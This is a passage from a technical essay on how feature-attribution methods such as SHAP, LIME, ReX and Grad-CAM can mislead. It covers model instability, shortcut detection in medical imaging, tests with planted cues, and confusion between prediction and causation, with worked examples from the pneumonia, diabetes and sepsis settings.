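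Two models can make the same decision and still have different SHAP scores. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets between models that predicted the same yes-or-no class. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the SHAP scores was below 0.5, and models of different types, such as trees and linear models, had the least similar scores. Models that predict the same class can still give different probabilities. For example, two models can both classify a patient as high-risk while one returns 55% and the other 95%. SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs and the baseline, so two models that returned the same number for every possible record would have identical scores. The comparison therefore shows that a decision doesn't determine its explanation, but not that SHAP misdescribes either model.

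Correlated features make this kind of instability unavoidable. If a hospital retrains its sepsis model and the new version switches from one blood pressure reading to another that is correlated with it, the ranking must either swap the two readings or tie them, or it will be wrong about one of the models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, formalize this argument as a computer-checked theorem. They also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68%.

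They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%, and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter in models of this kind. But a hospital investigating an alert needs the scores of the model that produced it, and averaging in 24 models the hospital never used would make those scores less accurate.

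### Comparing scores with known effects

Fokkema and colleagues note that developers can build models whose explanations hide the models' biases. An auditor therefore can't take the scores on trust and needs to check them against effects established in another way.

Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, tried to check SHAP scores against a regression model with readable coefficients. They trained the model on about 1.2 million hospital stays to predict hospital readmission or death, then compared its largest coefficients with its highest SHAP scores. The two lists differed, and the researchers concluded that SHAP had failed to recover the model's reasoning.

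But the lists would differ even if SHAP worked perfectly. The main comparison was between coefficients for the first week after discharge and SHAP scores for a 30-day prediction. A more basic problem is that coefficients and average SHAP scores measure different things. The inputs are yes-or-no features. In a linear model, the average size of such a feature's SHAP score is 2p(1 − p)|w|, where w is the coefficient and p is the share of patients who have the feature. A condition that affects 1% of patients and has a coefficient of 1 gets an average of 0.02, while one that affects half of them and has a coefficient of 0.1 gets 0.05. SHAP would rank the common condition first because it accounts for more of the variation between patients, even though the rare one has ten times the effect on the model's output for anyone who has it.

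Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured effects by intervening inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they turned up individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much more the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful".

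Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The direction of the scores was not reliably related to the direction of the effects. Yet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the non-linear probe. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that matter.

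Averaging explains the result about direction, at least for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear model, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the background data. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly chance and can have either sign. The probe's weights, which don't include this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. For single sentences, where no averaging is involved, SHAP's scores for active features matched the direction of the effects slightly more often than not, with correlations of about 0.1.

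The weak correlation for size may not be due to a flaw in SHAP either. The scores explain the probe, but the interventions changed GPT-2, and a probe can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 itself hardly uses. The experiment shows the risk of drawing conclusions about one model from an explanation of another. It is weaker evidence about whether SHAP describes the probe accurately.

### ReX and sufficient sets of pixels

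For images, a tool called ReX produces causal explanations that can each be checked with a single run of the model. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a smallest possible set of pixels that is enough to produce the same classification when a fixed filling replaces the rest of the image. Finding the smallest set would take too long, so ReX searches for a small one. In the paper's tests, the sets it found averaged 3% to 5% of the image.

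ReX first divides the image into four parts and covers them in every combination. It gives each part a degree of responsibility. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part's pixels get a responsibility of 1 if that part alone is enough to keep the classification, or 1/5 if it belongs to a smallest sufficient set of five parts. ReX then divides the most responsible parts further and repeats the process. Finally, it uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class.

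CHAI calls ReX causal but not SHAP or LIME, although all three run the model on altered inputs. SHAP and LIME combine the results of many runs into a number that need not match the result of any single run. ReX returns a set of pixels after confirming that the model gives the same class when given only those pixels.

Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels can be treated as causally independent because covering one part of a photograph doesn't alter the rest. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually all the covered images are unlike the training data. The result also depends on the fill value. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), this is typically zero, which usually means black. In the lesion example, covering the black spot with black changes nothing, so ReX would report that the skin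 alone was sufficient and leave out the spot.

Knowing that a set of inputs is sufficient for an output also doesn't tell us what the model would return without that set. In the earlier example, the model returns the larger of two pixel values, and both pixels are white. Either pixel is enough on its own, so both have a responsibility of 1, but covering just one of them doesn't change the output.

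## Can attributions reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

A developer looking for faults may only need to notice that the model uses something it should ignore, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. Attribution scores can help with this even if they don't predict the model's response to every edit. A cue like the stamp is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Accuracy tests miss shortcuts when the test images come from the same source as the training images, because the shortcut works on both. Attribution methods have had some of their clearest successes in finding shortcuts, starting with the paper that introduced LIME.

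### Snow and message headers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked. Next they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

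The study had no control group that looked at the images twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, probably because both of the model's mistakes suggested it. Still, the increase from 12 to 25 of the 27 students is large. Snow also suits LIME because it fills patches of the image that LIME can switch off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no choice of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

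Their second example was a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified about 94% of the messages held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two topics, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers also trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words. It scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so someone choosing by the usual accuracy test would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

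Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both classifiers to people recruited online who were not machine-learning experts, and most could tell which would work better on new text. In another experiment, participants marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers deleted those words and retrained it. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of participants' time for each final classifier, accuracy had clearly improved on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. The retraining result is better evidence than the snow study because it measures performance on new data instead of people's opinions. Participants were better at picking the classifier with LIME, but they could also do it with a cruder method that removes the most influential words one at a time.

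### Networks that recognise the hospital

Medical images contain many traces of where and how they were taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

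They trained a network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test images | What ranks the patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | The network | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | The network | 0.805 |
| NIH only | The network | 0.733 |
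| Indiana | The network | 0.815 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | The hospital's pneumonia rate alone | 0.861 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one separately. In most pairs drawn from the combined images, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other patient from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by hospital gets 0.861 (last row).

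Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heat maps marked the corners of the images and a metal token that technicians place there to show left and right. Because these maps explain the hospital network, they show what a pneumonia network could use but don't establish that it did.

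The evidence for that comes from an experiment with the training data. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were distributed between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia because the two were now correlated.

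The heat maps could also have led to the wrong repair. The token stood out, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in the map's grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would have left the shortcut in place. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated emergency-department scans from ward scans without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

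### COVID-19 detectors and a million-fold change in the odds

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their positive images often came from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design with 408 positive images from published figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

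To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows copied from the published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained networks to redraw negative images to look positive and positive images to look negative. These networks changed the lungs, which suggests that the images contained real signs of disease, but they also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

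The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the score rose sharply. These edits show that the model responded to such cues, but they involved too few images to show how many of its predictions depended on them.

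Heat maps can help reveal reliance on a wrong cue that a test at another hospital would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues carry over from one data set to another. In both of their data sets, the patients' position differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A model that used such a cue might pass an external test without detecting the disease.

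### Four scanners of the same make

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts even among devices of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and uses the resulting ultrasound to map properties such as blood oxygen. Each of the four devices they examined had its own noise pattern, caused, for example, by broken sensors. After the researchers corrected the images for the visible faults, a network could still tell two of the devices apart with an AUC of 1.0.

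They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease and varied how strongly the disease correlated with one device in the training images. With no correlation, performance stayed stable whichever device the test images came from. With a moderate correlation, performance fell as soon as the correlation weakened or reversed in the test images. With a perfect correlation, the network classified patients by device.

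The heat maps, made with a variant of Grad-CAM, mostly marked the tissue in the middle of the image when there was no link. As the link grew stronger, the marked area moved to the edges and the space above the skin, and finally to an arc that matched one device's noise. This is good evidence that a heat map can reflect a real shortcut, because the researchers controlled the shortcut and the maps changed with it. But the researchers had already measured the devices' noise, and a doctor without those measurements would have had no particular reason to connect an arc above the skin with a broken scanner.

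Researchers can't use published successes to estimate how often heat maps fail, because shortcuts that nobody found go unreported. Instead, they have to plant a cue and check whether the methods detect it.

### Planting the answer

Planting a cue is difficult because a network may ignore it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that tests with planted cues assume the network learns to use all the planted features and no others, which training doesn't guarantee. They avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier test, where each kind of animal always had the same kind of background. A network trained on those pictures could reach high accuracy using only the animal or only the background, so a map that marked the animal wasn't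 necessarily wrong.

Zhou and colleagues solved this by taking photographs of two similar bird species and assigning the labels at random, so that the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every image with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers tested heat maps on those.

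For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered area. The researchers added up the absolute scores there and divided by the total for the image. SHAP did best of the five methods, ahead of LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. On average, it placed 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%. The other 31% went to pixels that couldn't predict the label by themselves.

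The test may be a little too strict for some alterations. A network can detect that one area is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the picture, and a faithful map would then attribute some importance to the rest. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which the network can detect without that comparison.

Further results showed when the maps were least reliable:

- The maps often found a watermark more easily when it was there than when its absence led to a negative prediction. The network seemed to look for the watermark and return "negative" if it found none, and a map has trouble marking something that is missing.
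- Making the alteration more conspicuous raised its share of the attribution consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. No method was reliable for faint alterations, which are the ones that people most need help to find.
- As a network became more accurate during training, it had to rely more on the alteration. Again, only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear increase.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the species still partly predicted the label. They calculated the smallest share of credit that Shapley's rule would give the altered area. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the main test, because SHAP's results need not match the calculation. The calculation divides a network's accuracy between two large groups of pixels, whereas SHAP divides one prediction among many features.

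The researchers ran a similar test on text. They randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then used "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. Some language networks compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a sentence, and people sometimes read these weights as explanations. The articles were the only words that predicted the label, but they received just 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

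Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The developers train another model that is certain to use a known cue, then check whether their chosen method finds it. A hospital could do this by stamping a small mark on some of its own X-rays. If the method found the mark, that would show it can find marks of that kind, but would be little evidence that it can find blur or scanner noise.

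### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user, unlike the developer in a dry run, doesn't know where to look. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as defective if more than 85% of those images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

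They then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, 1 means identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. All the images in this comparison contained the tag.

| Images | Gradient: defective network | Gradient: normal network | Guided backpropagation: defective network | Guided backpropagation: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
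| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dogs, the gradient's map looked slightly more like the ideal map when the network was normal. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave similar results. A tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps tend to trace edges even in networks with random weights, which may explain why the maps marked the tag when the network ignored it. So an auditor who sees a highlighted tag needs to change or remove it and run the model again before concluding that the model relies on it.

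None of the methods reliably revealed that the network relied on the blurred background, even to someone who knew about the blur. As with the sepia photographs, a map can show where the network responded but not that it responded to sharpness.

If the user doesn't suspect a tag, the images under inspection may not contain one, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of defective and normal networks on images without the tag and concluded that they gave no useful warning. The evidence for this is less clear, because the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak on their own scale. But a user with only one network has no normal one to compare it with, and the maps of two sound networks might differ too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal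 unknown cues, and offers more hope that some of them can.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad's maps. The maps made people more cautious, but 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among those who were warned. Only TCAV brought the median down to 2. This method measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag".

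The snow study had a more encouraging result, probably largely because of its design. Its students had all studied machine learning, the cue was easy to name, and two of the ten predictions were mistakes that revealed it. All of these advantages may be missing when a model relies on a shortcut in practice.

Researchers can also search for suspected cues without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains networks to recognise one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast, and then checks whether that property alone separates the positive cases from the negative ones. It did in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. This approach can find the kind of cue that heat maps miss, but someone has to think of the property first. Because it tests the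 data instead of the model, it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a particular model uses it.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

For real diseases, radiologists' outlines of the affected area are the closest substitute for a planted answer. CheXlocalize, a public benchmark from 2022, contains such outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the outlines, and three others marked the same images to set a human standard. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used the benchmark to test language models that can read images.

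The benchmark's developers used it to test seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. They also measured the hit rate, the proportion of cases in which the map's brightest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM generally performed best, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the human standard and its hit rate was 29% lower.

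The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% lower. Its maps were worse for findings that were small, long or irregular, probably partly because its grid was coarse, with cells about 140 pixels wide on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The maps beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), but didn't beat them on hit rate for any. High overlap is hard even for people to achieve, and the three radiologists' best average was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

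*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found a similar gap. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the network DenseNet-121, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. A newer vision transformer did worse, at 38.1%. On images from two hospitals in Vietnam, the rates were 32.7% for DenseNet-121 and 22.4% for the transformer.

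An average hit rate hides large differences between findings. DenseNet-121's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of the NIH cases, but the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a dot printed at a fixed position might do almost as well. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that in ordinary photographs a box placed without looking at the image is a strong baseline, and that chest X-ray benchmarks had not included this comparison. It adds that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in the NIH collection, after seeing a keyword for the finding. The NIH hit rates therefore depend on one person's judgment in each case.

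### A miss may be the model's fault or the map's

If the brightest point on a heat map misses the lesion, the model may have used a shortcut that the map correctly identifies. Or the model may have used the lesion, and the map may have highlighted the wrong area. Both could also be wrong, with the model using a shortcut and the map highlighting something else. A hospital that always blamed the model would sometimes discard one that worked well.

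It is hard to tell from a heat map whether a model relies on the wrong cue. In the CheXlocalize study, the networks detected pacemakers, tubes and other medical devices very well (AUC 0.969), yet the brightest point of the map was on a device only 35.5% of the time. The networks may instead have recognised the kind of X-ray that seriously ill patients get, or Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have missed the thin tubes. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares the map only with the radiologists' outline, not with the network's computation.

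A map that highlights the expected region is ambiguous too. In the photoacoustic study, Bender and colleagues identified the device with an AUC of 0.98 from an image patch only 3 millimetres wide. A map that marked only tissue would look reassuring even if the network had used the scanner's noise within that tissue.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so many of the positive X-rays in the NIH collection show one. The tube often lies close to the trapped air, so a blurred heat map could cover both. A network that had learned to detect the tube would then appear to detect the disease, but it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Erasing the tube from the image and running the network again would help show whether the network relies on it, provided the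 network did not respond to traces of the edit.

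## When do the scores mislead about causes in the world?

A chest tube on an X-ray shows that the patient has been treated, and treatment can also distort predictions made from an ordinary table of medical data. Even if every column is relevant to the disease, leaving the model no shortcut to use, and the attribution describes the model perfectly, changing a high-scoring feature may not help the patient and may do harm. This is because a predictive model learns the associations in its records, whatever their cause, and a faithful explanation reflects those associations.

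The most famous example involves models that people could read directly, without LIME or SHAP, so the explanation method cannot have caused the problem.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

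The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. In a causal graph, asthma raises the risk of death directly but lowers it by more through a second path, asthma → intensive care → death. The model had no input for intensive care because it was meant to help decide who should be admitted.

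Suppose, as an invented example, that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but 8% die in intensive care. Among other patients, 11% die under their usual care. If one patient in ten has asthma, the average risk is 10.7%. A model that uses only asthma predicts an 8% risk for an asthmatic patient, and SHAP gives asthma a score of −2.7 percentage points. Both numbers are correct for the records, but if the hospital sends the patient home because 8% is below average, the risk rises to 25%.

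The negative score even has the right sign for asthma's causal effect under the hospital's existing routine, in which having asthma gets a patient more care. It misleads only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care, because asthma then no longer leads to intensive care.

The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same pattern, they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They had not found the pattern by inspecting the neural networks, but assumed it was there because the training data contained it. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

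Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it. In the invented example, setting it to zero raises the estimate to about 11%, still less than half the 25% risk at home. No method could learn that 25% from these records, because every asthmatic patient in them received intensive care.

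Treatment may be only part of the explanation. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors might also admit them with milder pneumonia, so the asthmatic patients in a hospital's records would be less ill to begin with. Any of these would make asthma look protective.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that treatment can have this effect. The study used intensive-care records collected at one hospital over three decades. In the most recent set, the risk of death rises with creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, until creatinine reaches about 3.5 mg/dL. Above that level the risk falls, and the use of continuous kidney replacement therapy increases. The risk from high sodium also drops above 150 mEq/L,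 where staff give more water and electrolytes. This doesn't prove that the extra treatment lowers the risk, but it is hard to see why else the risk would fall as kidney failure gets worse. A SHAP chart for a patient with very high creatinine could correctly show that it lowered the predicted risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues warn that software that chose treatments from these patterns might try to keep creatinine high.

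### Common causes, recorded and unrecorded

The pneumonia model also predicts a lower risk for patients who were not tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues think doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the patient's condition is a confounder that affects both testing and survival. Cancelling everyone's test would not save lives, even though "not tested" lowers a patient's predicted risk.

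In SHAP's own documentation, Dillon and colleagues warn that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". To demonstrate this, they simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, and trained a tree-based model to predict the decision from eight features. Because they wrote the simulation's rules, they could compare the SHAP scores with the true effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
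|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts lower the prediction | Small increase | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Advertising | More spending raises the prediction | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which both increase renewal |
| Bugs reported | More reports raise the prediction | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Sales calls | More calls raise the prediction, but too little | Larger increase | Another feature takes part of the credit |
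| Economy | A better economy raises the prediction | Similar increase | No important difference |

The first three features in the table had the highest average scores, and all three scores would mislead a manager. A company that acted on them would cut discounts, buy useless advertising and treat bugs as good for renewals. The model was still good at forecasting renewals, its original purpose, since customers who report bugs do renew more often.

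A statistician can correct the error for advertising because the data include both causes of advertising spending. Dillon and colleagues adjusted for them with double machine learning, which predicts both the spending and the renewals from the other features, then checks whether the parts it failed to predict are related. They found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method still estimated a large negative effect, because no column recorded how much each customer needed the product. Analysts have to find out how the sales team sets discounts to know whether the data omit a cause like this. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients who look frail, but the records don't include frailty.

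Dillon and colleagues designed their simulation to produce these errors, so it doesn't measure how common they are. But it shows that the highest scores can be the least useful for choosing an action.

### When a mediator takes the credit

A true cause can score too low if the model includes a variable that lies between that cause and the outcome. In the sepsis example, the graph was catheter → urinary infection → sepsis. Suppose a catheter raises the chance of infection from 5% to 25%, and an infection raises the chance of sepsis from 4% to 24%. Patients with a catheter then have a 9% chance of sepsis and those without have a 5% chance, so inserting a catheter raises the risk by four percentage points. Marginal SHAP still gives the catheter a score of zero, because the model uses the infection instead.

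If the hospital removes the infection column and retrains the model, the catheter's contribution becomes the full four points, assuming nothing else affects both catheter use and sepsis. This makes the new model more useful for deciding whether to insert a catheter. But it is worse for raising alerts, because it predicts less accurately without infection, the more informative feature.

Sales calls lost credit in the same way in the renewal simulation. On the scale that the simulation converts to a probability, each call adds 0.005 directly, 0.015 by creating another interaction with the customer, and 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. The model included interactions as a separate feature, which received most of the credit. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its scores were closer to the true effect.

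The simulation assigns sales calls at random, so nothing confounds them. But randomising a treatment doesn't guarantee that its SHAP score will reflect its full effect, because the model must also leave out variables that the treatment affects.

### Breakfast, glucose and diabetes

Many of the best predictors in medicine are effects of the disease, such as low blood pressure in sepsis. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) use school grades to illustrate the problem this creates. A teacher can use a student's grade to estimate how many hours the student worked, but raising the grade won't change those hours.

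An effect of the disease can also distort the scores of other features. Martin and Haufe show this with their patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. Their simulated glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfasts average 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. The graph is diabetes → glucose ← breakfast. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so knowing only what a patient ate gives no information about the disease.

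We can work out the best linear predictor of diabetes from G and C. Subtracting breakfast's contribution from the reading leaves G − 0.4C = 85 + 40Y + U. Y has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the slope of the best line through this corrected reading is

40 × 0.1275 / (40² × 0.1275 + 10²) = 5.1/304 ≈ 0.0168.

This is the coefficient of G. The coefficient of C is −0.4 times as large, or about −0.0067. The average reading is 115, so the predictor is

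estimate = 0.15 + 0.0168(G − 115) − 0.0067(C − 60).

For a linear model, the marginal SHAP scores are the two terms after 0.15. Here they are for two patients with the same glucose reading:

| | Average breakfast | Large breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate (grams) | 60 | 85 |
| Glucose reading | 125 | 125 |
| SHAP score of glucose | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| SHAP score of breakfast | 0 | −0.17 |
| Estimated chance of diabetes | 32% | 15% |

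The patient who ate 25 grams more than average gets a score of −0.17 for breakfast, larger in magnitude than the average risk of 0.15. The score is negative because the extra food explains 10 points of the glucose reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of disease. Someone reading the chart might wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

If this patient had actually eaten 25 grams less at breakfast, the glucose reading would have been 115 instead of 125, both scores would be zero, and the estimate would still be 15%. The model therefore handles a real change of breakfast correctly. Its estimate changes only if someone edits the breakfast entry without changing the glucose entry, and the score of −0.17 describes that edit.

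Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Breakfast alone explains none of the variation in diabetes and glucose alone explains about 50%, but together they explain about 67%.

Conditional averaging doesn't solve the problem. Martin and Haufe used conditional scores, and large breakfasts still counted as evidence against diabetes. Adding breakfast size first leaves the estimate unchanged, but adding it after glucose lowers the estimate. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so the score is smaller but still negative.

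Researchers knew about suppressors long before SHAP. As Martin and Haufe recount, Haufe and colleagues observed in 2014 that even linear models give suppressors weights that make them look relevant, so using a readable model doesn't prevent the mistake. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues showed the same weakness in many popular explanation methods. In their simple test problem, one approximation of the Shapley value gave the suppressor a score of zero, but Martin and Haufe point out that this holds only for that problem and that approximation.

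A suppressor can itself be a cause of the outcome, and the same mechanism can then reverse its score. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high body mass index (BMI) increases the risk of diabetes. The model also uses the patient's glucose and average blood sugar, both of which rise with BMI and with diabetes. BMI alone is positively associated with the disease. But a given blood sugar level is weaker evidence of diabetes in a heavier patient, so a high BMI lowers the predicted risk once blood sugar is taken into account. The negative contributions outweigh the positive one, and high BMI gets a negative score overall. A patient who trusted this score might see no reason to lose weight.

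A negative bar could thus mean that a feature protects against the disease, that it explains away another piece of evidence, or that patients who have it receive better treatment. The bar looks the same in all three cases, so the reader has to know something about the disease and the hospital to tell them apart.

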